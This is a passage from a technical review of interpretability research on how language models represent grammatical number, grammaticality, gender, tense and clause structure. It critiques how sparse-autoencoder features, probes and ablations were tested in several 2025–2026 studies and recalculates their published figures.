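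Suppose that four features each supply a quarter of the plural signal $u$, and that the preference for a plural verb is $u^2$, on a scale where a singular sentence scores 0 and a plural sentence scores 1. Removing one feature from the plural sentence lowers $u$ from 1 to 0.75 and the preference from 1 to 0.56, which closes 0.44 of the gap between the two sentences. Adding one feature to the singular sentence raises $u$ from 0 to 0.25 and closes 0.06 of the gap. These invented figures are close to the 0.45 and 0.06 that Solinsky and Pakhomov report for feature 469 in Pythia-70m. In this example, adding all four features at once would close the entire gap. Swapping Pythia's plural features together could show whether the same is true in that model, but the published shares are for single features.

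The verb score could also contribute. Its penalties for side effects pull scores towards zero, which changes the score more for sentences that start further from zero. If plural sentences score −3 and singular ones +1, penalties that multiply both scores by 0.6 would close 0.3 of the gap for plural sentences and 0.1 for singular ones, even if the ratios between verb forms stayed the same. The side effects would have to be severe to produce a share of 0.64 in this way. Ruling this out would require separate unmodified scores for singular and plural sentences.

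### Whether the singular is a default

Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the models treat the singular as the unmarked number, so that the plural has a feature and a noun without it counts as singular. Linguists call such a contrast privative, as opposed to a binary contrast, in which singular and plural each have their own mark. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that linguistic and brain studies also treat the plural as the marked number, and think the asymmetry probably comes from the language that people and models learn from.

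They base this partly on how SAEs work. Training discourages negative feature values, so if the model actively marked singular nouns, one would expect some features to have high values on them. They found such noun features in only two cases, feature 5548 in Llama and some features in Pythia-70m for long relative clauses.

But a sparse, non-negative code could produce plural features even if the model represented the two numbers symmetrically. If every singular noun had the value −1 on a single number direction and every plural noun +1, the SAE could not represent the contrast with one feature that ranges from −1 to +1, because feature values cannot be negative. It could instead give "dog" and "dogs" a shared feature that includes the −1, and add a plural feature worth +2 for plural nouns. Singular nouns would then need one active feature and plural nouns two, an average of 1.25 per noun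 if three quarters of nouns in the training text are singular. The reverse arrangement, with an added singular feature, would need an average of 1.75. Separate features for "dog" and "dogs" would need only one per noun, but the SAE would have to learn twice as many noun features.

In this example, the SAE has a plural feature and no singular one only because plural nouns are less common. This may not have happened in Pythia or Gemma, but because it could have, counting plural features cannot settle the question. Training an SAE on equal numbers of singular and plural nouns would help test this explanation. If the plural features came only from word frequency, singular features should become about as common as plural ones.

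Another check is to compare singular nouns with words that have no number. If the singular is just the absence of a plural mark, singular nouns should have about the same values as non-nouns. Yao and colleagues made this comparison for the ten subject neurons in Pythia-1b, using 447 noun pairs and 144 verbs, adjectives, adverbs and function words. Three of the neurons show the pattern:

| Neuron | Singular nouns | Plural nouns | Other words |
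|---|---|---|---|
| 3793 in the sixth layer | −0.10 | 3.31 | −0.11 |
| 5060 in the tenth layer | −0.11 | 3.55 | −0.09 |
| 1535 in the thirteenth layer | −0.08 | 2.87 | 0.01 |

All ten neurons respond to plurals, but their outputs hardly differ between singular nouns and non-nouns. This supports the default reading without relying on an SAE. However, the neurons' activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17, so singular nouns could have much lower inputs than non-nouns and still produce almost the same outputs.

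The limit does not explain why none of the ten neurons responds to singular nouns, because a neuron could just as well have high values on them. At the last token, three of the circuit's eight neurons have high values after singular subjects. One of them, neuron 4146 in the fifteenth layer, has a mean value of 1.67 after singular subjects and −0.05 after plural ones, and it promotes singular verbs. Pythia-70m also has a feature for singular subjects on the word after the noun (1119) and a feature for singular verbs (3016). If these models have a privative contrast at all, it applies to the noun, not the whole path to the verb.

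The evidence for a singular default is stronger at the verb. In Pythia-70m, feature 3016 selects singular verbs unless a plural subject suppresses it. Very early in training, before learning agreement, Pythia-1b and the ten versions of Pythia-410m that Yao and colleagues studied favored singular verbs whatever the subject. This early pattern could reflect how common "is", "was" and "has" are in the training text, and it is also weak evidence of how the finished model represents a singular noun.

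Llama's feature 440 shows why the two asymmetries need separate explanations. It marks plural nouns, as expected if singular is the default, but adding it has a larger effect than removing it. A strong singular default should make it harder to turn a singular sentence plural than the reverse. Yao and colleagues report that a single direction carries number at the subject noun in each layer of Pythia-1b, which would allow a more direct test of the default. If non-nouns fall near singular nouns along that direction, the singular is probably the unmarked case, and if they fall midway between singular and plural, it isn't. This test would avoid both the SAE's bias toward sparse codes and GELU's lower limit.

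### A plural-verb feature that follows the other noun

Amplifying feature 961 in the fifth layer's MLP on the last token makes plural verbs more likely, but the feature's activation normally depends on the number of the noun in the relative clause rather than that of the main subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov discovered this only after the feature had passed their tests across many verbs and sentences, when they recorded its activation for all four combinations of singular and plural in the two nouns.

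Swapping the feature's value between the two sentences of a minimal pair would have revealed this. "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees" have the same noun in the relative clause, so the feature has about the same value in both, and swapping it changes almost nothing. Amplification instead gives the feature a value that neither sentence would produce.

The feature may still have a grammatical role. After "The athlete that the managers", the next verb has to agree with "managers", so a feature that follows this noun and promotes plural verbs would be useful. In the same perceptron, Solinsky and Pakhomov found some verb features that the model uses only in this construction, and 961 could be one of them. It could also respond to the verb in the clause. In their sentences "sees" always agrees with "woman", so we cannot tell from the values which of the two words matters.

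If feature 961 has the same effect at its ordinary values, it would worsen agreement in "The dog that the women see", because "women" would activate it strongly and it would push the main verb towards "are" instead of "is". Ablating it there should then improve agreement, even though amplifying it made it look like a feature that produces agreement. A test at ordinary values could check this prediction.

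### Plural features with no effect on the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov claim, without giving a count in the text or appendix, that more features in Pythia-70m mark plural nouns than affect the verb, so one cannot calculate a failure rate from the claim. Their full search of the embedding layer found eight effective features, but they don't say how many other features there separate singular from plural nouns.

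Even the figure of eight features depends on the cut-off. In sentences with a relative clause after the subject, raising the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.5 would leave four (97, 365, 1173 and 108). Conversely, some features affected the verb but had no important link to any other feature, so their place in the path remains unknown.

The ten subject neurons in Pythia-1b show a much closer match between marking and effect. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by how much higher their average value is on plural than on singular nouns. Six of the ten ranked first in their layer, and the others ranked highly. These rankings do not give a success rate either, because Yao and colleagues started from neurons with an estimated effect and selected partly for the difference between singular and plural. They did not separately test the next most plural-selective neurons in each layer to see how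 many have no effect.

Their results over the course of training suggest where some inactive plural markers could come from. For each saved version of a model, they counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject it takes to achieve at least half of the full effect, both by ablation and by swap. Pythia-1b trained for 143,000 steps:

| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
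|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |

Accuracy was already 99.0 per cent at step 2,000 and ended at 94.8 per cent, so the circuit shrank long after the model had learned agreement. The later groups consisted mostly of neurons from the earlier ones, so hundreds of neurons stopped being necessary for this level of control. Some of these may still be more active on plural nouns, which would make them category matches with little remaining effect on the verb. This is a conjecture, because Yao and colleagues do not report the later activity of the neurons that dropped out.

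The most important attention heads also changed. At step 2,000, two heads in the last layer carried most of the information about grammatical number, but from step 18,000 onwards the most important head was in the fourteenth layer. The ten versions of Pythia-410m differ in their random starting point. In the eight that trained without serious disruption, the number of neurons needed fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end of training.

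In the other two versions, training had sudden setbacks, and the number of neurons needed rose again. One version needed 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, and none of the 12 were among the 30. It could still make verbs agree throughout the setback. A neuron can therefore pass the causal test at one checkpoint and fail it at a later one, even though the model still chooses the right verbs.

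## Features that respond to ungrammatical sentences

A number feature is active in ordinary grammatical text, where it can help the model choose the right verb. Hardy and Padó looked instead for violation detectors, which should be inactive in grammatical sentences, become active when a sentence breaks a rule, and make that sentence less probable. A model can have number features without having any detectors. After "The sisters", it can give "bakes" a low probability by predicting "bake", without any feature that responds to the error once it has occurred. So if candidate detectors fail the causal test, that is not evidence against number features.

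### Grammaticality as a hidden variable

The hypothesis draws on a theory of how text comes about. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain the probability of a sentence $s$ by two hidden variables. The message $m$ is what the writer means, together with the choice between equivalent wordings. The variable $g$ is 1 if the writer expresses the message according to the rules and 0 if the writer makes an error:

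$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical form, that errors have a small probability $\epsilon$, and that a writer can make $K$ different errors at any step. The grammatical sentence then has a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)P(m)$. A version with one particular error has a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)\,\epsilon\, P(m)/K$, provided that no other message is likely to have produced it. The message cancels out of the preference margin:

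$$M \approx \log\frac{K}{\epsilon}$$

Minimal pairs are useful because, when two sentences express different messages, the ungrammatical one can get a higher probability if its message is more probable. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons.

Hardy and Padó describe their search for detectors as a search for $g$ inside the model. However, Hu and colleagues' theory is about where text comes from, and a model could reproduce the same probabilities without any feature that represents $g$.

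### Six models and three criteria

Hardy and Padó tested GPT-2 small, three Gemma 3 models (270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters) and two Qwen3.5 models (2 and 9 billion). They divided BLiMP into 13 phenomena, one more than usual because they count s-selection separately. In each model they examined four layers, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of its depth. For each phenomenon and layer, they chose the features with the highest sensitivity scores as candidate detectors. They set these features to zero and, as a control, did the same to random features.

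They required a set of candidates to meet three criteria in the same layer:

- Effect: ablation makes the ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than random ablation.
- Stability: the log-probability of the grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average, and the change does not differ significantly from that under random ablation.
- Preference: ablation favours the ungrammatical sentences over the grammatical ones, again more than random ablation.

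The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion in at least one layer. The numbers in brackets show how many of these also passed the significance test.

| Criterion | GPT-2 | Gemma 270M | Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | Qwen 2B | Qwen 9B | Total of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 11 (9) | 13 (13) | 13 (13) | 8 (8) | 10 (10) | 6 (6) | 61 (59) |
| Stability | 6 (6) | 4 (0) | 2 (1) | 4 (4) | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 19 (12) |
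| Preference | 10 (5) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 8 (4) | 9 (3) | 30 (15) |
| All three | 2 (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 4 (1) |

For stability, a significant difference should count as a failure. The number in brackets presumably means that the candidates also passed the comparison with random features, though Hardy and Padó don't explain it.

All three criteria held in 4 of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon, and the results were significant in only one of them. Most candidates met the effect criterion, but it is the easiest to meet. The sensitivity score favours features with large activations, so ablating the candidates probably removes more from the activation vector than ablating random features does.

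In GPT-2, the candidates for subject-verb agreement meet the effect criterion but fail the others. Ablating those in layer 10 made the typical ungrammatical sentence about 30 per cent more probable (a rise of 0.263 in log-probability) and the typical grammatical one about 26 per cent more probable (0.229), while random ablation made both about 2 per cent less probable. The rise for grammatical sentences is far above the stability limit of 0.05. The preference margin fell by about a fifth, from 0.154 to 0.121, compared with a fall of 0.001 under random ablation. Hardy and Padó still count this result as a failure on preference because of the formula they use.

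### What the preference criterion measures

Let $L$ be a sentence's log-probability before ablation and $L'$ its log-probability afterwards. The effect and stability criteria use changes, such as $L'(x_{\text{bad}}) - L(x_{\text{bad}})$. The preference criterion instead requires that, on average:

$$L'(x_{\text{bad}}) - L'(x_{\text{good}}) > 0$$

The left side is the preference margin after ablation with its sign reversed. The criterion therefore asks whether the model now prefers the ungrammatical sentences, whatever it preferred before. To find out what the ablation did, one has to subtract the starting margin:

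$$M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{after}} = \big[L'(x_{\text{bad}}) - L(x_{\text{bad}})\big] - \big[L'(x_{\text{good}}) - L(x_{\text{good}})\big]$$

Hardy and Padó publish enough GPT-2 figures to calculate this fall for every phenomenon. A positive fall means the ungrammatical sentences gained relative to the grammatical ones.

| Phenomenon | Change, ungrammatical | Change, grammatical | Fall in margin | Margin before | Margin after |
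|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Determiner-noun agreement ("this dog") | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Anaphor agreement ("herself") | −0.17 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 3.82 | 3.77 |
| Filler-gap (question words and their gaps) | +0.59 | +0.20 | 0.39 | 0.08 | −0.31 |
| Island effects | −0.80 | −0.73 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.004 |
| Negative polarity ("ever", "any") | +0.25 | +0.17 | 0.08 | −3.82 | −3.90 |
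| Argument structure (objects a verb takes) | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| S-selection (such as verbs that need a living subject) | +0.43 | +0.22 | 0.21 | −0.77 | −0.98 |
| Control and raising ("likely to", "eager to") | +0.02 | −0.09 | 0.11 | −3.07 | −3.18 |
| Binding (what "himself" can refer to) | +0.09 | +0.08 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | +0.38 | +0.29 | 0.08 | 3.44 | 3.36 |
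| Quantifiers | +0.44 | +0.13 | 0.31 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| Irregular forms ("broke", "broken") | +0.08 | +0.02 | 0.07 | −0.69 | −0.75 |

Ablation shifted the margin toward the ungrammatical sentences in 12 of the 13 phenomena. Hardy and Padó mark the preference criterion as met for eight, exactly those with a negative margin after ablation. In seven of these, the margin was already negative before ablation. Ablation reversed a preference for grammatical sentences only in the filler-gap case.

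Island effects are among the eight ticks, but they are the only row in which the ungrammatical sentences did not gain. GPT-2 started with a slight preference for the ungrammatical sentences, and ablating the candidates almost removed it, which is the opposite of what ablating a detector should do. The row still passes because the margin remained just below zero. In determiner-noun agreement, the ungrammatical sentences gained 0.14, but the row fails because GPT-2 still preferred the grammatical ones afterwards.

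The formula is hardest to satisfy for the phenomena that a model handles best. To pass on anaphor agreement, the candidates would have to lower the margin by more than 3.82. This may be why only one phenomenon meets the criterion in each Gemma model, if those models began with positive margins nearly everywhere. The Gemma models use a different type of SAE from the other three, which could also explain the result.

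GPT-2 prefers the grammatical sentence in 80 per cent of all pairs, so it is surprising that so many margins start below zero. These averages could come from a few pairs with very large negative margins, from ungrammatical sentences with fewer tokens, or from pairs whose two sentences don't mean quite the same thing.

The binding row contains an error. The starting margin can be calculated from either the candidate ablation or the random ablation, and the two results agree to within 0.0001 in the other 12 rows. In the binding row, the candidate ablation gives 1.05 and the random ablation gives −0.06. The published control value of +0.0604 is probably a misprint, since a value of about −1.044 would make the row consistent.

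The significance tests compare candidate ablation with random ablation of the same sentences, so they do not depend on the starting margin. The ungrammatical sentences gained significantly more under candidate ablation than under random ablation in seven phenomena: determiner-noun agreement, filler-gap, s-selection, control and raising, binding, quantifiers and irregular forms. Subject-verb agreement is not among them. GPT-2's candidates are therefore weakly selective for about half the phenomena, a better result than under the combined criteria.

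### When a grammatical sentence counts as unchanged

None of the 13 GPT-2 rows meets the stability criterion. Six fail both parts of it. The other seven show that the significance test is a poor measure of stability:

- For island effects, the grammatical sentences changed by −0.73 and did not differ significantly from the control, which changed by −0.01. The effect probably varied so much between sentences that the test could not detect a consistent direction. Only the limit of 0.05 prevented a pass. The same happened with filler-gap, control and raising, and binding.
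- For irregular forms, the grammatical sentences changed by only +0.016, less than the +0.029 under random ablation. The difference was significant, so the row fails. Determiner-noun agreement and argument structure also stayed within the limit but failed the test.

A non-significant result means the data did not show a difference, which can happen because the effect is small or noisy. With enough sentence pairs, even a negligible difference becomes significant. Hardy and Padó use a strict threshold of 0.00025 to correct for the number of tests. This makes the effect and preference criteria harder to meet but the stability criterion easier, because a non-significant result counts as a pass for stability. An equivalence test would suit the question better because it checks whether the data show that the difference from the control lies within a chosen range, such as −0.05 to +0.05.

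Determiner-noun agreement and irregular forms would meet all three criteria on average if stability were judged only by the 0.05 limit, and preference by the fall in the margin. The result for determiner-noun agreement would still be sensitive to the choice of limit, because the grammatical sentences changed by 0.046, just under 0.05.

Testing several layers also makes it easier to pass by chance, because a phenomenon passes if it meets the criteria in any of four layers. If irrelevant features had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing in each layer, they would pass in at least one layer 34 per cent of the time. This bias favours detectors, so it makes the low count of joint passes more convincing.

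But the two sets of GPT-2 results do not match. The counts by model include two phenomena for which a single layer meets all three criteria, while the detailed results include none. Hardy and Padó say such differences arise because the detailed results use the layer that meets the most criteria for each phenomenon. That rule should have selected any layer that met all three, so something else must have changed between the analyses. Readers therefore cannot tell which phenomenon produced the only significant result in which all three criteria were met.

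They also conclude that the best layers lie in the middle of the network, but for eight of the 13 phenomena the best layer is layer 10 of GPT-2's 12, the deepest of the four tested. For the other five, it is layer 7.

### A detector can only affect later words

A feature that detects a grammatical error can change only the probabilities of the words after the error, because the model calculates each word's probability before processing that word. In "The sisters bakes", the model has already calculated the probability of "bakes" when the feature becomes active there. In "The girl hurt himself.", only the full stop follows the error. A real detector could therefore have almost no effect on the sentence's score, even if it responded to every violation.

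The candidate features can affect the probability of the wrong word itself only through their activity on earlier words, where no violation has yet occurred. The two sentences often share those words. Ablating a feature there changes the probabilities of the remaining shared words by the same amount in both sentences, so both log-probabilities rise or fall together. This may explain much of the shared rise of about 0.23 for subject-verb agreement, if the ablation covered every token.

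Researchers could check this by ablating the candidates only from the wrong word onwards in the ungrammatical sentence, and from the corresponding word onwards in the grammatical one. The shared beginning would then contribute nothing to either change. BLiMP's annotations mark the wrong word in 40 of its 67 sets.

### Three explanations for the negative result

Hardy and Padó first suggest that the sensitivity score may have missed the right features. The score uses only activations and grammaticality labels, and Guo and colleagues proved that such information cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Hardy and Padó also cite several studies in which the features that respond to something are rarely the same as those that affect the output. Ranking features by the gradient of the preference margin would test this explanation. Ranking them by the gradient of the ungrammatical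 sentence's log-probability would not be enough, because it would again select features that make both sentences more probable.

Averaging the score over a whole phenomenon could also hide detectors. If a phenomenon has eight sets of pairs and a detector responds to violations in only one, its average is an eighth of its score on that set. A feature that responds slightly to all eight could rank higher.

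The second explanation is that the SAEs did not learn separate violation features, or absorbed them into others. Even the top-ranked feature alone mostly failed on stability, so Hardy and Padó think single features mix violations with other information. This fits the second explanation, but a poor choice of feature would give the same result.

Finally, the relevant features may be spread over several layers. Ablating those in one layer then leaves the rest intact, and later layers may recompute the missing information. A first test would be to ablate the candidates in all four layers at once and, as a control, ablate random features in the same layers.

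### Evidence for a general grammaticality signal

Hardy and Padó found no candidate feature that all 13 phenomena share. Two other studies found that models contain a general signal of grammaticality, though neither intervened on it.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe separated BLiMP's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than the models' sentence probabilities did. Probe scores and sentence probabilities were only weakly correlated on BLiMP, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.31. The probe did worse than sentence probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences, so it was not simply responding to oddness in general.

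Probes that used about ten neurons still worked well, and even randomly chosen neurons carried some of the signal. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over most layers, with an unusually large share in a few neurons. This supports the idea that ablating 15 features in one layer would leave much of the information in place.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models, including GPT-2 small. Their probe was a single direction, computed by subtracting the average vector of the ungrammatical sentences from that of the grammatical ones. When they computed the direction from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook, the probe detected violations in at least 27 of BLiMP's 67 sets for every model except the smallest. Detection means beating a probe with shuffled labels by at least five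 percentage points, so it does not imply high accuracy.

Directions from one phenomenon often worked for others. Accuracy was higher when directions were tested on the same phenomenon, but excluding those tests lowered the success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average. To rule out sentence probability as the explanation, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

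Li and Kim also removed from each probe the average direction of 26 other grammaticality probes, after which the probe could no longer detect violations. Removing the average direction for properties such as plausibility and truth made little difference. This is good evidence that the grammaticality probes share one direction, but Li and Kim changed only the probes, not the model.

A shared direction is compatible with Hardy and Padó's result. Both probing studies mainly used activations at the final punctuation mark, which affect the probabilities of later text but cannot change the score of a sentence that has already ended. Li and Kim also found a signal at the wrong word, and none just before it. That signal could affect the rest of the sentence, but fewer probes succeeded at that word than at the end.

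A causal test of the final signal would therefore have to include text after the sentence. One could remove Li and Kim's direction at the full stop and measure whether the model then assigns a higher or lower probability to errors in the next sentence. The signal could help prediction if errors tend to cluster in the training text. Li and Kim consider this possibility but don't know whether errors do cluster.

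In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) intervened on individual entries of the residual stream in seven models. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of minimal pairs, they selected the 1 per cent of entries (768 in GPT-2 XL) whose size at the last token differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these entries to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random entries. Across models, the average drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model.

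These drops do not show that the entries detect violations, because accuracy also falls when a model loses information it needs to predict the correct word. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether grammatical sentences kept their probability.

Their comparison shows that different sets share some of their selected entries. The entries selected for subject-verb, determiner-noun and anaphor agreement overlapped by 15 to 23 per cent with one another, but by only 6 to 8 per cent with those for other phenomena. Random selections would overlap by 1 per cent. For quantifiers and irregular forms, even sets within the same category overlapped little, which supports the concern about averaging scores over a whole phenomenon. No model had an entry that was among the selected 1 per cent for all 67 sets, though one entry in the Gemma model was selected for 52.

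## Gender, tense, clause structure and other languages

Three studies from 2025 intervened on SAE features for properties other than English number. One covers the past tense and linking verbs, another covers number, gender and tense in several languages, and the third covers clause boundaries. Only the third measured the model's preference between two next words. The other two used a language model or a classifier to judge changes in the text the model wrote.

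### The past tense and linking verbs

Jing and colleagues intervened on six phenomena in Llama-3.1-8B and report results for five. For each phenomenon, they changed the three features with the highest FRC, one at a time, and averaged the results. They set each feature either to zero (ablation) or to 10 (amplification). GPT-4o then compared the first 100 tokens of the changed model's answer with the unchanged model's answer and judged which showed more of the phenomenon. Amplification succeeds if the phenomenon becomes more prominent, and ablation if it becomes less prominent. The controls are random features from the same layer. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

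| Phenomenon | Amplified | Random control | Ablated | Random control | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 | 8.3 |
| Linking verbs | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 | 12.0 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 | 46.9 |

Four of the five phenomena showed a larger effect than the control under both ablation and amplification, and similes did so only under amplification. Some of the differences are very small. Jing and colleagues report 50 trials per condition, so the 4-point advantage from ablating the past-tense features amounts to two texts. With 50 independent texts, a standard two-proportion test would find a significant effect for politeness in both directions, for linking verbs and similes only under amplification, and for the past tense in neither direction. All the published rates are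 multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests that each condition really had 25 texts, and that would make the evidence even weaker.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of two effects, where $P$ is a success rate:

$$E_{\text{ablate}} = \frac{P_{\text{feature}} - P_{\text{random}}}{P_{\text{feature}}}, \qquad E_{\text{amplify}} = \frac{P_{\text{feature}} - P_{\text{random}}}{1 - P_{\text{random}}}$$

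For politeness, these are 24/44 (0.55) and 28/68 (0.41), and their harmonic mean is 0.47. If an effect is negative, Jing and colleagues replace it with half its absolute value, so that a feature that works in only one direction doesn't score zero. But this rule rewards effects in the wrong direction. An ablation effect of −0.4 would count as 0.2, more than the 0.17 that linking verbs achieved. Similes score above zero only because ablating their features did worse than ablating random ones. If the two had done equally well, the score would be zero.

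An activation of 10 is also far outside the usual range. In layer 8, which contains the past-tense feature in the table, the features selected for English morphology reach an average maximum of only 0.35 on sentences that contain their phenomenon. If the past-tense feature is typical, amplification raised it to almost 30 times that level. When asked for a story about itself, the amplified model produced fragments such as "They: told:". Past-tense forms became more frequent, but the text was no longer coherent.

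Damage of this kind can also make an ablation look successful, because broken text may contain fewer polite phrases or similes regardless of what the changed feature represents. Jing and colleagues saw signs of this when they changed up to four simile or politeness features together. As they changed more features, amplification succeeded less often and ablation more often, and the same happened with random features.

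GPT-4o's judgement is weaker evidence than a preference margin because it measures how prominent a form is in a text, not whether the model uses the form where the grammar requires it. A feature that makes past-tense verbs more likely everywhere would pass the judge's test. Amplifying that feature would raise the margin for "slept" over "sleeps" after both prefixes in a pair, for example "When Mary is in the bed, she" and "When Mary was in the bed, she". Swapping the feature's value between the two prefixes would show whether it carries the first verb's tense to the second.

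### Number, gender and tense across languages

These prefix pairs come from Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical property, such as gender in French, they trained a linear probe on sentences from annotated corpora, representing each sentence as the sum of its middle-layer activation vectors. They then used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affected the probe's output, and kept the top 32 features for each probe.

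The lists for different languages often share features. The overlap for a single property reached 50 per cent, measured as shared features divided by all distinct features in the lists. For two lists of 32, that is about 21 features in common. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Features for different properties overlapped much less, by 13.9 per cent on average, although masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6 per cent. That higher overlap is plausible because a word such as French "il" marks both.

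The overlap between languages may come partly from the SAEs, which Brinkmann and colleagues trained on mostly English text. When they replaced Llama's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 93 per cent of its predictive performance in English, 85 per cent in Turkish and 81 per cent in Chinese, relative to a model with those activations set to zero. An SAE trained on little Turkish is unlikely to learn many features specific to Turkish, so the probes for Turkish would mostly draw on features that English also uses.

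Jing and colleagues compared English and Chinese features for 24 phenomena and found less overlap in morphology and syntax than in meaning and language use. This doesn't necessarily contradict Brinkmann and colleagues' results, because Chinese lacks many of the inflections they studied.

### Why ablation did not test the model's grammar

Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature listed for at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' accuracy fell to an average of 61 per cent. Ablating only the quarter of these features with the widest and strongest influence reduced it to 64 per cent, so a small group of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop.

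However, this ablation does not involve the model's later computations. The probe and the SAE use the same layer, and the probe is linear. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $b$ a constant, the probe's output before its conversion to a probability is:

$$s = b + w \cdot \sum_t h_t$$

Setting feature $j$ to zero at every token changes it by:

$$\Delta s = -(w \cdot d_j) \sum_t z_{t,j}$$

Neither formula includes a later layer or a next-word probability. The fall in accuracy therefore shows where the probe gets much of its information about number or gender, but not whether the model uses that information. The result is a category match, even though it came from an intervention. Brinkmann and colleagues had also selected the features for their effect on these probes, so ablating them was likely to reduce accuracy.

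They tested the model's output with translations among English, French, German and Turkish. For each property, they inspected the shared features and chose one that was easy to interpret. At the last token of every generation step, they set this feature to a multiple of the highest value it had reached in 20 million tokens of multilingual text. A probe then classified the finished translation, and the intervention succeeded if the probe classified it differently from the unmodified translation. They used 64 examples for each combination of property and translation direction.

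Intervening on a single feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and the same feature could do this in several languages. This is the study's best evidence that one language's features can affect another's output. But for some properties, one feature often wasn't enough. Brinkmann and colleagues also had to adjust the strength of the intervention for each property and language, and some interventions produced nonsense. They compared the results with unmodified translations, not with the effect of random features, so it is unclear how often an equally strong intervention on random features would have changed the probe's answer.

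An intervention counts as selective if it leaves the predictions of the probes for all other properties unchanged. Most interventions met this condition, but an intervention with no effect would always meet it, so selectivity is informative only together with the success rate.

Brinkmann and colleagues warn that some features with a large effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on generation, though they call this observation anecdotal and give no count. Their prefix pairs, such as "Les docteurs", which calls for "sont", and "Le docteur", which calls for "est", would allow a more direct check. They used such pairs to confirm that Llama chooses the right form and to supply sentences for translation. Swapping the value of a shared number feature between the two prefixes and measuring the margin between the two verb forms would show whether the feature affects agreement in French, without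 setting it to an extreme value.

### Subjects, objects and the ends of clauses

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2025) measured preferences between next tokens in garden-path sentences, which seem at first to have one structure but turn out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill", a comma as the next token makes "the bill" the object of "signed", whereas "was" makes it the subject of the main clause. In "The guitarist knew the song", a full stop makes "the song" the object of "knew", whereas "was" makes it the subject of an embedded clause. They used 24 sentences of each type. Pythia-70m preferred the comma in the first type and "was" in the second.

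Hanna and Mueller used integrated gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affected the difference between the two probabilities. In Pythia-70m, 65 features passed their threshold for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences. They labelled all of these by hand. Most features in the early layers respond to a single word, such as "the", while many in the later layers concern sentence structure. Examples include:

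- feature 835 in the fourth layer, which is active on the subjects of embedded clauses
- feature 14907 in the fifth layer, which is active where a subordinate clause could end
- feature 8505 in the fifth layer, which is mostly active on objects and on nouns in prepositional phrases.

Features for both readings of an ambiguous sentence are usually active together. On the sentences tested, more than half of the structural features for each reading were active. Separate probes for sentence structure also assigned some probability to both readings.

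To change the preference in the "signed" sentences, Hanna and Mueller set the subject features on the final noun to 2.0 and the object features there to zero. They also set the features for the end of a clause to 2.0 on the verb and zero on the noun. Pythia then preferred "was" to the comma. In the "knew" sentences, they set the object features to 2.0 and zeroed both the subject features and the features for verbs that introduce a clause. The model then preferred the full stop. Making the same changes to equally large groups of random features had almost no effect on the preferences.

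They repeated the intervention and the random controls on 7,952 sentences of the "signed" type and 7,948 of the "knew" type, and the preferences reversed as before. These sets include the sentences they used to find the features, but two dozen sentences out of nearly 8,000 cannot account for the average result. How well the effect carries over to new words depends on how many different nouns and verbs the sets contain.

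This intervention combines ablation with amplification, so it does not show which of the two reversed the preference. The structural features for each reading had average values between 0.27 and 0.41 on the ambiguous sentences, so the amplified value of 2.0 is about five to seven times their average. Setting the features to their values in unambiguous sentences would be a better test.

In Gemma-2-2B, the interventions again moved the preference in the expected direction. After the intervention on the "knew" sentences, the full stop had a probability of 0.004 and "was" had a probability of 0.000000001. The full stop was far more likely than "was", but together they accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the probability. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that other continuations probably became more likely than either.

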